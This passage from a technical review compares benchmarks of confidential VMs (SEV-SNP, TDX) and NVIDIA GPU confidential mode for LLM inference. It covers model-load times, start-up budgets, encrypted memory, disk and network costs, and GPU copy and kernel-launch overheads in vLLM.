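| Same pool, created in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

A GPU context is a program's working session on the GPU. In confidential mode, copies between the processor and GPU have to queue within a context, but copies in different contexts can run at the same time. Yin and Wang's loader therefore divides the weights among eight contexts.

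Contexts are slow to set up in confidential mode. Creating eight of them took 5.2 seconds, removing them took 3.9 seconds, and allocating transfer memory took 0.3 seconds. A simple version that created a new context for each of the model's 15 files still took 254 seconds. Keeping the contexts open between files cut this to 20 seconds. The fastest version creates them before loading begins and removes them in the background afterwards.

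In confidential mode, the default loader took 34 times as long as the fastest one. This is the "34x model-load slowdown" in the paper's abstract. The ratio compares two loaders and does not measure how much confidential mode slows loading. Yin and Wang did not report results for the same loaders in normal mode, and each time is from a single run.

Their transfer tests allow a rough estimate of how much time confidential mode itself could add. On the B300, one context copied data to the GPU at 11.3 GB per second in confidential mode and 55.5 GB per second in normal mode. At those speeds, copying 63 GB takes 5.6 seconds in confidential mode and 1.1 seconds in normal mode, so slower copying would account for about 4.5 of the 287 seconds. Yin and Wang attribute the long default time to software that parses, prepares and transfers the weights in sequence, and note that two very different GPUs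 took almost exactly the same time. Some of that software may also run more slowly in confidential mode, but only a matching run in normal mode could show whether it does.

### An illustrative start-up budget

Adding up the stages gives a rough total startup time for a pod that serves GPT-OSS-120B on one GPU. The measurements come from different machines, so the total is an illustration, not a prediction. The example uses TDX, 256 GB of guest memory, a 15 GB image and weights already on a disk attached to the pod.

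| Stage | Slow network, default loader | Fast network, pooled loader | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM boot | 24 s | 24 s | Misono and colleagues |
| GPU driver | 10 s | 10 s | Assumption |
| Attestation | 1 s | 1 s | Holmes and colleagues' 0.2 s, plus an allowance for the GPU |
| Image download | 120 s | 12 s | 1 or 10 gigabits per second |
| Accepting memory for the image | 7 s | 7 s | Misono and colleagues |
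| Loading weights | 287 s | 8 s | Yin and Wang |
| Total | 449 s | 62 s | |

Measurement is not listed separately because the boot time already includes the hardware's measurement of the first code to run, and hashing a kernel with the processor's built-in instructions takes only milliseconds.

With the default loader, loading the weights takes 64% of the startup time and downloading the image takes another 27%. Booting the encrypted VM takes about 5%. Changing only the loader cuts the total to 170 seconds, of which the image download takes 71%. With a fast network as well, the total falls to 62 seconds, and the VM boot becomes the longest stage at 24 seconds. For a large model, the loader and the network are therefore worth speeding up before the boot process.

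The budget also gives a rough estimate of how much longer a confidential pod takes to start than an ordinary container on bare metal. If the host already has the image, the ordinary container skips every stage except loading the weights. The confidential pod then takes 54 seconds longer on the fast network and 162 seconds longer on the slow one, plus any difference in loading time. If the ordinary container has to download the image too, the gap shrinks to about 42 seconds.

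The 62-second total is optimistic. The 8 seconds for loading don't include creating the GPU contexts, which a new pod would have to do at some other stage. Reading 63 GB of weights through memory that the guest has never used could also add as much as 27 seconds, at the TDX rate for accepting pages. If the pod has to download the weights, that adds another 51 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, or more than eight minutes at 1 gigabit per second. An ordinary container has to download them too, unless the host has kept a copy. After loading, vLLM usually compiles code for the GPU and records sequences of operations for later replay, which lengthens the start for both confidential pods and ordinary containers.

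## Component tests of encrypted memory, disk and network

Even without a GPU, a running confidential VM can lose speed when the processor reads main memory, when the guest hands control to the host, and when data moves to or from a disk or network card. Misono and colleagues timed all three on the machines they used for their boot tests. The AMD machine had a 96-core EPYC 9654P, and the Intel machine had two 56-core Xeon Platinum 8570 processors. Both ran Linux 6.8 in the host and the guest. The team tied each virtual processor to a physical core, switched off hyper-threading, and disabled all memory encryption for the normal VMs. Intel provided the Xeon machine and approved the results for publication.

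### Memory encryption and page ownership

Data is encrypted in the memory chips but not in the processor's caches, so a program waits for decryption only when the memory controller has to fetch data from the chips and decrypt it. Decryption made a random read from memory 16 nanoseconds slower on both machines.

The hardware also has to stop the host from secretly swapping one page of the guest's memory for another. SEV-SNP does this with a reverse map table, which records the owner of every physical page and the address that owner uses for it. The processor checks the table when it translates a program's address into a physical one, and it keeps recent translations and their check results in a small cache called the TLB. The checks therefore delay a program that jumps around a large amount of memory more often than one that keeps using the same pages. TDX also has an ownership table, and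 it marks each small block of memory with an owner bit that the hardware checks on every read.

| Test | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Random read on an idle machine | 16 ns longer | 16 ns longer |
| Peak memory bandwidth, five read-write mixes | 0.4% to 9.1% loss | 7.0% to 10.0% loss |
| Phoronix memory tests, average | 7.3% loss | 4.1% loss |
| CacheBench, one of the Phoronix tests | About 1% loss | 2% to 3% loss |
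| Simple call to the host | 3.9 µs, against 1.1 µs | 12.1 µs, against 1.8 µs |

On the AMD machine, copying large blocks of memory was about 10% slower in the confidential VM, but CacheBench, which tests the caches, was only 1% slower. Other studies also find that calculations on small amounts of data slow down only slightly. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard disk cipher ran 3% slower on 4 KB blocks in an SEV-SNP guest than in a normal VM. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that multiplying a matrix by a vector was 0.77% slower. A language model does much the same calculation for every token, but its weights take up gigabytes and don't fit in a processor's cache.

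Databases often search through more data than the cache can hold. In *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Zhang, Li and Sabek (2026) ran one database query with the same execution plan in a normal VM, where it took 14.9 seconds, and in a VM with SEV-SNP, where it took 18.3 seconds. The average instruction took 1.28 processor cycles in the normal VM and 2.33 with SEV-SNP. They attribute the increase mainly to address translation and ownership checks, but slower decryption would also raise the number, and the test doesn't separate the two. Cycle counts alone would greatly overstate the delay to the user, because the total number of cycles rose by 125% but the running time by only 23%. Much of the extra work must have run in parallel or filled time when the processor would otherwise have been idle.

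### Handing control to the host

A guest sometimes needs the host to do something, such as start a disk transfer or put an idle virtual processor to sleep. The switch from guest to host is called a VM exit. In a normal VM, the host can read the values it needs from the guest's registers. A confidential VM hides its registers, so the guest has to pass those values explicitly. With TDX, the switch also goes through Intel's trusted software module, which may be why exits take longer with TDX than with SEV-SNP.

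An exit takes only microseconds, but a program whose threads often sleep and wake can cause tens of thousands of exits a second. Misono and colleagues saw this when they ran BERT-Large, an older language model, on 56 virtual processors without a GPU. It processed 21.7 examples per second in a normal VM and 17.5 with TDX, a 19% loss. The TDX guest called the host about 99,000 times a second. At roughly 10 extra microseconds each, the calls added about one second of processor time per second, or less than 2% of what 56 processors provide. The rest of the loss probably arose because threads had to wait for each other, so one late thread delayed many. Processor use inside the guest fell from 88% to 74%, which fits this explanation.

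A guest can avoid many of these exits by polling, where an idle virtual processor keeps checking for new work instead of going to sleep immediately. Linux lets the operator set how long the processor checks before it sleeps.

| Set-up on the Intel machine | Examples per second | Assigned processor capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| Normal VM | 21.7 | 89% |
| TDX | 17.5 | 76% |
| TDX, polling for up to 0.2 ms | 18.2 | 79% |
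| TDX, polling for up to 1 ms | 20.1 | 94% |
| TDX, polling for up to 10 ms | 21.0 | Almost 100% |

The longest setting cut the loss to 3%, but it makes the guest look constantly busy to the host. This is a major drawback when the host shares its processors among many guests, though it matters little when the processors are dedicated to one inference pod.

Red Hat measured the worst-case delay in waking a program on a real-time-tuned server with two EPYC 9124 processors. The longest delay was 62 microseconds in an SEV-SNP guest and 49 in a normal VM. The extra 13 microseconds are less than 0.1% of a 20-millisecond gap between tokens. But each test ran for only ten minutes, and Red Hat recommends up to seven days for a reliable maximum.

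### How data passes through a bounce buffer

Linux calls its general-purpose bounce buffer SWIOTLB, short for "software I/O translation lookaside buffer". Older devices that could not reach all of a computer's memory were the original reason for it. When a program in a confidential guest reads from a virtual disk, the data takes this route:

1. The guest's disk driver prepares a place in private memory for the data.
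2. SWIOTLB reserves space in unencrypted shared memory and gives the driver that address to pass on.
3. The driver puts the request in a shared queue and notifies the host, usually with a VM exit.
4. The host or the disk writes the data into the shared space.
5. The host signals the guest that the transfer is complete.
6. The guest's processor copies the data into private memory, and SWIOTLB frees the shared space.

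For a write, the processor copies the data into the shared space before it notifies the host. Sending data through a network card works like a write, and receiving works like a read. SWIOTLB does not encrypt the data, so the guest has to protect it another way, typically with disk encryption or TLS, the encryption that secure websites use.

Large transfers suffer mainly from the copying and small ones from the exits.

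### Disk speed

Misono and colleagues ran fio, a disk benchmark, on a virtual disk backed by an entire physical drive. For large sequential transfers, fio moved 128 KB at a time and kept many requests open at once. SEV-SNP reduced read speed from 10.2 to 9.3 GiB per second, a 9% loss, but did not slow writes. TDX slowed neither reads nor writes. For small random transfers, the average loss was about 3% on both machines.

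Single small requests slowed down more. Averaged over four kinds of request, a 4 KB transfer took 16 microseconds longer with SEV-SNP and 54 microseconds longer with TDX. Constant polling removed this delay. In the large transfers, the extra copying rarely caused delays because the drives never reached their top speed and the processors had spare capacity.

Sommer and colleagues pushed the same model of AMD-side drive harder. They found that an SEV-SNP guest using the kernel's normal disk software reached at most 77% of a normal VM's read speed and 90% of its write speed. Their separate tests of disk protection show a larger gap:

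| Protection on the disk | Normal VM | SEV-SNP guest | Time for the guest to read 63 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s | 10 s |
| LUKS encryption, AES cipher | 10.3 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s | 15 s |
| LUKS encryption, AES cipher, with tamper checks | 5.9 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s | 15 s |
| LUKS encryption, AEGIS cipher | 8.1 GB/s | 5.1 GB/s | 12 s |
| dm-verity, tamper checks only | 3.4 GB/s | 2.5 GB/s | 25 s |

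The last column gives the time to read the weights of GPT-OSS-120B, the model in the start-up budget, at these speeds. LUKS is Linux's standard disk encryption, and dm-verity checks read-only data against stored hashes. An operator who wants to hide weights from the host needs encryption, so the second row is more relevant than the first. It shows a 60% loss of speed compared with a normal VM using the same encryption.

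Whether an encrypted disk noticeably slows model loading depends on the loader. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds for these weights, while the encrypted disk needs only 15 seconds to read them, so the disk is not the bottleneck. The fastest loader took 8.4 seconds, or 7.5 GB per second, so an encrypted disk at 4.1 GB per second would slow it down.

More threads can recover much of the lost speed. When one thread read large files through ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, the guest reached about 30% of the drive's top speed. With eight threads reading 1 MB at a time, it reached 11.2 of a possible 13.5 GiB per second. Sommer and colleagues also built a storage system that decrypts data as it copies it out of the shared buffer. It read large files at up to 13.3 GiB per second on a single core, with encryption and tamper checks. However, programs must use its library instead of ordinary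 file operations, so an inference server would need a modified loader.

A wrong processor setting can also slow down an encrypted disk. Sommer and colleagues found that AES encryption runs at about half speed if the guest cannot use the processor's AES and AVX-512 instructions. An operator can check whether the guest has these instructions before attributing a slow disk to the confidential hardware.

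### Network speed

Misono and colleagues measured network speed with iperf, which sends data as fast as it can. The sender ran on the host and the receiver in the guest, so no physical network limited the speed. They first tested TCP with eight queues and vhost, which moves the host's side of the work into the host kernel. They also forced a normal VM to use SWIOTLB to show how much of the loss comes from the bounce buffer.

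| TCP throughput with vhost | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Normal VM | 90.8 Gbit/s | 301.7 Gbit/s |
| Normal VM with SWIOTLB | 73.6 Gbit/s | 130.2 Gbit/s |
| Confidential VM | 71.9 Gbit/s | 119.9 Gbit/s |

The confidential VMs lost 21% on AMD and 60% on Intel, and the bounce buffer accounts for more than 90% of each loss. Part of the difference between the two machines arises because the normal Intel VM was more than three times as fast as the normal AMD VM, so it had more speed to lose. Without vhost, all the set-ups were much slower, and the confidential VMs were about as fast as the normal ones or faster.

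The drop in throughput also understates the extra work. The normal AMD VM used about 40% of its processor time to reach 90.8 Gbit/s, while the confidential one used all of its processor time to reach 71.9 Gbit/s, or about three times as much per gigabit.

UDP throughput fell even more, for a different reason. With 1,460-byte packets and a single queue, it dropped from 3.19 to 0.97 Gbit/s with SEV-SNP, a loss of 70% (the paper's text gives 75%). With TDX it dropped from 5.51 to 1.02 Gbit/s, or 81%, even though the guest's processors were idle 65% of the time. The guest repeatedly went to sleep between packets, and each sleep and wake-up involved slow exits.

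Sabanic and colleagues ran a similar test for Hacher on an older AMD EPYC 7713P, again with UDP and 1,460-byte packets. Their SEV-SNP guest reached only 17% of a normal VM's throughput. Polling again recovered much of the speed but used the processor heavily. The two teams overlap and both work at the Technical University of Munich, so the two results are not fully independent.

In Misono and colleagues' test, polling raised the SEV-SNP guest to 4.01 Gbit/s, faster than the normal VM, and the TDX guest to about 3.75 Gbit/s. The normal VMs did not use polling and might also have become faster with it, so these figures don't show that polling removes the whole disadvantage.

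### Token streams and model downloads

If each of the 1,600 tokens per second in the earlier example travels in its own 256-byte packet, the stream takes about 3.3 Mbit/s. At that packet size, the slowest set-up, a TDX guest with vhost and no polling, handled 190 Mbit/s, or about 93,000 packets a second, so the stream would use less than 2% of its capacity. The extra delay is also small. A ping to the SEV-SNP guest took 17 microseconds longer than one to a normal VM, which is less than a thousandth of a 20-millisecond gap between tokens.

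Inference servers usually stream over TCP with TLS rather than UDP, so a web-server test is a closer match. In Misono and colleagues' test of the Nginx web server, throughput over an encrypted connection fell by 10% with SEV-SNP and 31% with TDX. Constant polling reduced the losses to 4% and 10%. However, the test requested a tiny page as fast as the server could answer, whereas a language-model server spends most of each request waiting for the model.

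Downloading a model is more demanding, since the weights for GPT-OSS-120B take up 63 GB, or 504 gigabits. On a 10 Gbit/s connection, the network would be the limit, because both confidential VMs handled more than that even without vhost. On a very fast network, at the speeds measured on AMD with vhost, the download would take about 5.6 seconds in a normal VM and 7.0 seconds in a confidential (SEV-SNP) VM. Without vhost, it would take about 30 seconds in the confidential VM.

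A real download also has to decrypt the TLS traffic and store the data, and both tasks compete with the bounce buffer for processor time. Kata's default of one virtual processor would make this contention much worse, so an operator who downloads weights into a confidential pod should assign more than one.

### Language models on processors alone

When a model runs without a GPU, its weights are in the memory that the processor encrypts. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested this setup at ETH Zurich with Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models. They used two Intel servers, one with two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530 processors and the other with two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580s. Intel supplied hardware and helped fund the study.

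Their tests ran directly on the machine, in a normal VM, in a TDX VM, and in SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole VM. With one of the smaller server's two processors and prompts of 1,024 tokens, they found these overheads:

| Comparison | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Normal VM against no VM | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| TDX against a normal VM | 3.0% to 7.0% |
| TDX against no VM | 5.5% to 10.7% |
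| SGX against no VM | 4.8% to 6.2% |

The first row gives a rough estimate of the slowdown from moving a container into a VM, because an ordinary container should run at close to the speed of a program with no VM. By these figures, virtualization can slow inference about as much as confidentiality does. The percentages may not carry over to a GPU pod, because Kata's VM is configured differently and a GPU would do most of the calculation.

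Across their wider range of settings, Chrapek and colleagues reported that throughput fell by less than 10% and time per token rose by less than 20%. Several other models of 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%.

The overhead fell as the processor did more calculation for each piece of data it read. A server that handles many requests at once can read each weight from memory once and use it for all of them. With 8-bit weights, TDX's overhead fell from 9–11% for small batches to 6% or less for a batch of 64. With 16-bit weights, it was as low as 2% at that batch size. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead up to about 2,048 tokens, but beyond that it rose because the server had to read more stored data about the earlier text.

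TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24% for models that needed both processors in a server. Each processor has its own memory, and reaching the other's takes longer. Under TDX, the instructions that should have kept data close to the processor using it had no effect, and the hardware also encrypted traffic between the two processors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed both processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, slower than Chrapek and colleagues' estimate of human reading speed. With SGX, the overhead on two processors reached 230%.

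TDX also ignored requests for 1 GB memory pages and used 2 MB pages instead. Smaller pages require more address translations, and in normal VMs this change alone reduced performance by 3% to 5%. Comparing TDX with a VM that uses 1 GB pages therefore measures the effect of page size as well as encryption.

The study also compared costs, using Google Cloud's spot prices for processors. Generating a million tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 GPU (which lost 4% to 8% of its throughput to confidential computing) as on processors with TDX. This was for one request at a time, which leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused. At a batch size of 128 the costs were equal, and longer prompts also made the GPU relatively cheaper. Processors alone are therefore a reasonable choice for a small, lightly used model, but not for a busy service.

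### Smaller models and the cloud

*ConfBench* (De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing confidential and normal VMs. The researchers used it to classify 40 images with MobileNet, a small image-recognition model, on an 8-core Intel Xeon Gold 5515+ and a 16-core AMD EPYC 9124. MobileNet ran at close to normal speed under both TDX and SEV-SNP. Misono and colleagues found that AlexNet, an older image model, took 3% to 5% longer.

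Operating-system work slowed down more in ConfBench, with UnixBench ratios of 1.14 for TDX and 1.23 for SEV-SNP. In a test that wrote many 1 MB files, TDX took between 17% and 75% longer, depending on the programming language, while SEV-SNP ranged from 11% faster to 12% slower. Some other programs also ran faster in the confidential VM. De Murtas and colleagues examined several of these cases and found that more of the data the processor needed was in the cache. TDX was very slow in their early tests, until a firmware update made some programs up to ten times as fast. Old benchmarks of confidential VMs can therefore be badly out of date even on the same hardware.

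Foschine, Takazono and colleagues (2026) found no systematic slowdown in *A Reproducible Evaluation of Confidential Computing for AI Inference in Public Clouds*. They rented Google Cloud VMs with four virtual processors and ran a model that turns documents into lists of numbers for search. The SEV-SNP VM processed 11.5% to 13.1% more documents per second than the normal VM, and the TDX VM 4.8% to 5.9% more.

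Encryption doesn't speed up a calculation, so something else must have differed. A cloud customer cannot choose the physical server, its firmware, its storage path or the other customers on it. A server that was 18% faster, for example, would make a true loss of 5% look like a gain of 12%. The gains were similar at all four document lengths, so a lasting difference between the machines seems more likely than random variation. But Foschine and colleagues have no data from individual repetitions to test this, and they compare only the best result at each length. They also warn against attributing the gains to confidential computing.

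The baseline may contribute too. Some Intel servers also encrypt the memory of normal VMs unless the host's operator has turned this off, as Misono and colleagues did. A customer who compares a rented normal VM with a confidential one may therefore be comparing two encrypted VMs. That comparison is still fair for choosing between them, but it does not measure how much memory encryption slows the work.

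### From components to a served model

With a GPU, the same percentages apply to a much smaller part of the work. Suppose each decode step takes 20 milliseconds, including 4 milliseconds for the processor to schedule requests and prepare commands. If memory encryption makes the processor's work 7% slower, it takes 0.28 milliseconds longer. The whole step becomes 1.4% slower, or no slower if the delay overlaps with the GPU's computation, but a memory benchmark doesn't measure that overlap.

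The slowdown from exits is even harder to estimate from component tests. One extra 10-microsecond delay per step would hardly matter, but 100 in a row would add a millisecond, or 5% of a 20-millisecond step. The number of exits depends on how the server's processes wait for each other, whether they poll, and how many virtual processors they have, so estimating the slowdown requires counting exits in the actual server under a realistic load.

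The disk and network results don't measure the speed of copies to the GPU either, because NVIDIA's driver uses separate bounce buffers and encrypts the data in them. A server that keeps its model loaded may rarely use the disk, but it sends commands to the GPU at every step.

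## Microbenchmarks of the path between processor and GPU

A GPU calculates at practically the same speed in confidential mode as in normal mode. Yin and Wang had a B300 multiply 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, and it ran at 1,574 trillion operations per second in normal mode and 1,570 trillion in confidential mode, or 99.8% of normal speed. They also ran 96,000 multiplications as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the processor starts with a single command. The sequence took 7,029 milliseconds in normal mode and 7,038 in confidential mode.

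Arithmetic stays fast because NVIDIA does not encrypt the GPU's memory. The memory chips sit inside the GPU's package, where they are very hard to tap, so blocking access from outside is enough. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested this barrier in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by reading an H100's entire 16 MB control-register area from the host. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode.

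In one of Yin and Wang's tests on the B300, memory bandwidth fell from 3,156 to 2,879 GB per second, a 9% loss that they don't explain. The 96,000 multiplications lost almost no speed, even though they used 6.4 GB of weights, far more than the GPU's cache can hold. The memory test may therefore have included some work outside the GPU.

*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) reports a similar result for arithmetic on an older GPU, the H100, with TDX. Across a range of programs, the GPU's calculations took 0.48% longer on average in confidential mode. The exception was unified memory, which moves data to the GPU only when a calculation needs it. In normal mode, calculations with unified memory took 5.3 times as long as ordinary ones. In confidential mode they took 189 times as long, because the GPU had to wait for encrypted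 transfers. Inference servers normally avoid this problem by copying their data in advance.

### How a copy reaches the GPU

The barrier also stops the processor from writing directly into the GPU's protected memory, so a copy to the GPU takes a detour:

1. A program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, to copy some data.
2. The processor encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a cipher that also reveals tampering.
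3. The processor places the encrypted data in a bounce buffer in shared memory.
4. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches it over the PCIe connection.
5. The copy engine checks and decrypts the data and stores it in protected GPU memory.

Copies from the GPU take the same route in reverse. Each copy engine has separate keys for the two directions, and each channel numbers its messages so that the host cannot replay an old one.

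Asad and Grunseid observed the decryption directly. While a B200 sent 8.25 GiB to the guest, OpenSSL's decryption function ran 17,505 times, processing about 517 KB per call.

The GPU has dedicated encryption hardware, but the processor has to encrypt on its general-purpose cores. In Yang, Sonji and Jog's tests, one core could encrypt 3.36 GB per second, and the fastest copy reached 3.03 GB per second. On Asad and Grunseid's newer processor, one core could encrypt 13.9 GB per second, and copies reached about 10 GB per second.

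Small copies are slow for a different reason. Asad and Grunseid measured six sizes from 4 KB to 64 MB, and a simple formula matches all six results to within 10%:

time per copy ≈ 31 microseconds + size / (9.7 GB per second).

A 4 KB copy takes about 31 microseconds, nearly all of it fixed overhead, while a 64 MB copy takes about 7 milliseconds, nearly all of it proportional to size. The cipher accounts for only about 3 of the 31 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's figures, although they say that setting it up dominates small copies.

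### Pinned and pageable memory

Programmers who want fast copies usually put their data in pinned memory, which the operating system does not move. In normal mode, the GPU can fetch the data without involving the processor. Transfers from ordinary, pageable memory are slower because the driver must first copy the data to a pinned area.

Confidential mode can reverse this advantage. The Tinfoil study, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), tested both types on a B300. The table gives copy speeds to the GPU in GB per second.

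| Source and GPU | Memory type | Normal | Confidential | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Probably pinned | 55.5 | 11.3 | 80% |
| Verma and Drean, B300 | Pinned | 55.7 | 4 to 11 | 80% to 93% |
| Verma and Drean, B300 | Pageable | 19.2 | 15.0 | 22% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Probably pinned | 51.6 | 3.5 | 93% |

The memory was probably pinned, because the normal speeds are too high for pageable memory. Asad and Grunseid also report about 10 GB per second for large copies in confidential mode, but they don't explain why another of their tests reached only 3.5. Similarly, Yin and Wang measured 11.5 GB per second on the RTX Pro 6000 with one test program and only 5 with another. The 80% loss is therefore closer to a best case for pinned memory than to an average.

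In Yang, Sonji and Jog's tests on the H100, pinned and pageable memory were equally slow in confidential mode, at about 3 GB per second. The three researchers suspect that the driver moves pinned data page by page, because NVIDIA's profiler labelled the pinned copies as "managed", its term for unified memory. Verma and Drean, who used a much newer driver, guess that NVIDIA has not optimised pinned transfers. Developers who pinned memory for speed may want to test whether it still helps in confidential mode.

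### Streams, contexts and threads

CUDA programs also speed up copies by running several at once in separate streams, which are queues of work within one GPU context. Yin and Wang timed copies of 32 bytes from the GPU. In normal mode, going from one stream to 16 cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds. In confidential mode, it stayed about the same, at 40 and 39 microseconds. It also stayed about the same on an H200, at 35 and 34 microseconds.

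Large copies did not benefit from more streams either. On the RTX Pro 6000, one context stayed at about 5 GB per second however many streams it had, but 24 contexts together reached about 35 GB per second. On the B300, several processes, each with its own context, together reached 34 GB per second to the GPU and 40 GB per second from it, or 62% and 70% of normal speed.

Yin and Wang attribute this to the GPU's limited number of secure copy channels. All streams in a context share the same channels, but a new context adds more. The fast model loader described earlier relies on this.

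Using more processor threads within one context doesn't speed up copying to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB per second with one thread and 5.4 with 16. They conclude that encrypted copying can scale only across GPUs, but they tested only one context. Yin and Wang's results show that copying with one GPU can be much faster when several contexts are used.

Yin and Wang also tested whether encryption limits the speed. When they disabled the processor's AES instructions, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. Disabling only the widest versions of these instructions reduced it by 3.4%, so they conclude that the cipher is not the bottleneck. Their conclusion probably holds only when several contexts are used, since one context could not have reached 40.4 GB per second. When Asad and Grunseid made large copies with one context, encryption kept a core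 busy 77% of the time, so a faster cipher would probably help there.

### Why asynchronous copies block

In normal mode, a program can request an asynchronous copy and continue with other work while the GPU moves the data. In confidential mode, the thread that requested the copy has to wait while the processor encrypts or decrypts the data. Yin and Wang found that PyTorch, the library underneath most inference servers, still accepts a request for a non-blocking copy but then blocks the thread for the whole transfer without warning the program.

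The delay can be much longer than the copy. After each decode step, the server reads the new tokens back from the GPU. They are only a few bytes, but they don't exist until the GPU has finished the step. Verma and Drean explain that a scheduler waiting for this copy cannot prepare the next step, so the GPU sits idle after finishing its work. Some inference servers avoid this by moving the wait to a separate thread.

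Copies can still overlap with calculations if the calculations are long enough. Yang, Sonji and Jog tested this with up to 64 streams and calculations of 1 or 100 milliseconds. The longer calculations hid more of the copying time, but extra streams helped less in confidential mode than in normal mode.

### How a kernel launch reaches the GPU

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). To launch one, the processor writes a command with the function's location and inputs, and the GPU fetches it. Confidential mode also has to protect these commands, because the host could otherwise read or change them.

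CUDA's launch code is closed, but Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's open-source driver for unified memory starts work on the GPU. The driver encrypts the commands and leaves them in a bounce buffer. A short command sequence already in the GPU's protected memory decrypts a launch command, which then decrypts the actual work and starts it. When the work is done, the GPU sends back an encrypted signal. Gu and colleagues suggest that CUDA launches may work similarly, but call this speculation.

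| Test | Normal | Confidential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, one launch | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.6 |
| Verma and Drean, B300, one launch | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5 |
| Verma and Drean, B300, launch and wait for result | 14 µs | 55 µs | 3.9 |

Asad and Grunseid's ratio of 3.5 is the added launch time divided by the normal launch time, so their confidential launches took about 4.5 times as long as normal ones. Their launches took about 31 microseconds when the confidential VM had eight GPUs. Verma and Drean also found that launch overhead doubled from one Blackwell GPU to several, though not on Hopper, and they don't know why. Yang, Sonji and Jog measured a smaller increase on the H100, where launches took 1.42 times as long as normal on average.

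The studies disagree about what makes launches slow. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, a small controller on the GPU, and cite Gu and colleagues in support. But Gu and colleagues did not time launches, and they found that CUDA handles launches largely without the part of the driver that communicates with this controller. Verma and Drean report that most of the extra time passes before encryption begins.

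Yang, Sonji and Jog suggest that TDX slows kernel launches. They traced a launch and found that the guest allocated a bounce buffer and called the host to make private memory shared. This could explain why the first launch of a kernel is especially slow, but it is less convincing for later launches, which could reuse the buffer.

### The launch-count model

Asad and Grunseid propose that launches explain most of the slowdown on a single GPU. Each launch takes 15.7 − 3.45 = 12.25 microseconds longer, so

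added time per decode step = number of launches × 12.25 microseconds.

The first test used a small program that imitates a decode step with about 181 launches. The program can launch its operations separately or replay them all as one CUDA graph.

| Launch method | Normal | Confidential | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

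The graph removed nearly all of the added time, which is strong evidence that the number of launches matters. But the formula predicts an increase of only 181 × 12.25 = 2,217 microseconds for separate launches, or 60% of the measured increase. Even if the launches did not overlap with the GPU's work at all, 181 launches of 15.7 microseconds plus 2,500 microseconds of GPU work would take 5,342 microseconds, a millisecond less than the measured time. Either launches take longer in a realistic step than in isolation, or something else also slows the step.

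They then applied the model to vLLM serving Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with a batch of eight requests. vLLM used CUDA graphs but split them at every attention layer, so each step still needed many launches. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a 33% loss. Each step produces eight tokens, so its duration rose from 4.51 milliseconds (8 / 1,772) to 6.79 milliseconds (8 / 1,179). The increase of about 2.3 milliseconds matches the total for 185 launches at 12.25 microseconds each.

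The arithmetic is correct, but the match is not independent evidence, because Asad and Grunseid calculated the 185 launches by dividing the slowdown by the time per launch. They say that 185 equals the number of pieces into which vLLM splits the step, but they don't report a separate count. The number is plausible, since a model with 36 layers, for example, would have 37 graph pieces and would need about four more launches per layer to reach 185. But if each launch added 20.5 microseconds, as in the imitation decode step, about 111 launches would explain the slowdown equally well.

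Their run without CUDA graphs is a better test. Throughput fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second, so each step took about 30.5 milliseconds longer. For the formula to explain that increase, each step would need nearly 2,500 launches. Counting the launches with and without graphs would show whether the same time per launch fits both runs.

### Launches or small copies

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to small copies instead. They profiled vLLM on a B300 while it served Qwen3.6-27B to 128 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell 26%, from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second, and time per output token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds.

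Almost all of the added time came from one operation, which allocates a small piece of pinned memory and copies it to the GPU. The 1,138 such copies in the profile took an average of 32 microseconds each in normal mode and 1,389 in confidential mode. This difference accounts for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds added to the whole run. Copies into existing memory slowed only from 25 to 31 microseconds.

Yin and Wang give two reasons for ruling out launches as a cause. The first is that their chain of 96,000 multiplications ran at normal speed, but the processor started that chain with a single command, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of many launches. The second is that vLLM slowed down equally in both modes when they turned CUDA graphs off. The other studies contradict this second result. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, turning graphs off increased the throughput loss from 33% to 48%,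 and in Verma and Drean's it added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead.

There is also strong evidence against small copies as the cause, from Yin and Wang's own experiments. When they changed vLLM to reuse pinned memory instead of allocating it each time, TPOT rose by 0.7 milliseconds. If allocation had caused the delay, the change should have removed most of the 8.7 milliseconds.

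The copies were probably waiting for earlier work to finish, and a profiler counts that wait as part of the copy. If the copy is removed, the thread may wait at the next one instead. Yin and Wang estimate the set-up time at 330 microseconds per copy, which is only a quarter of the increase they measured. That estimate can't apply to every copy, because their 32-byte copies took only 40 microseconds in total.

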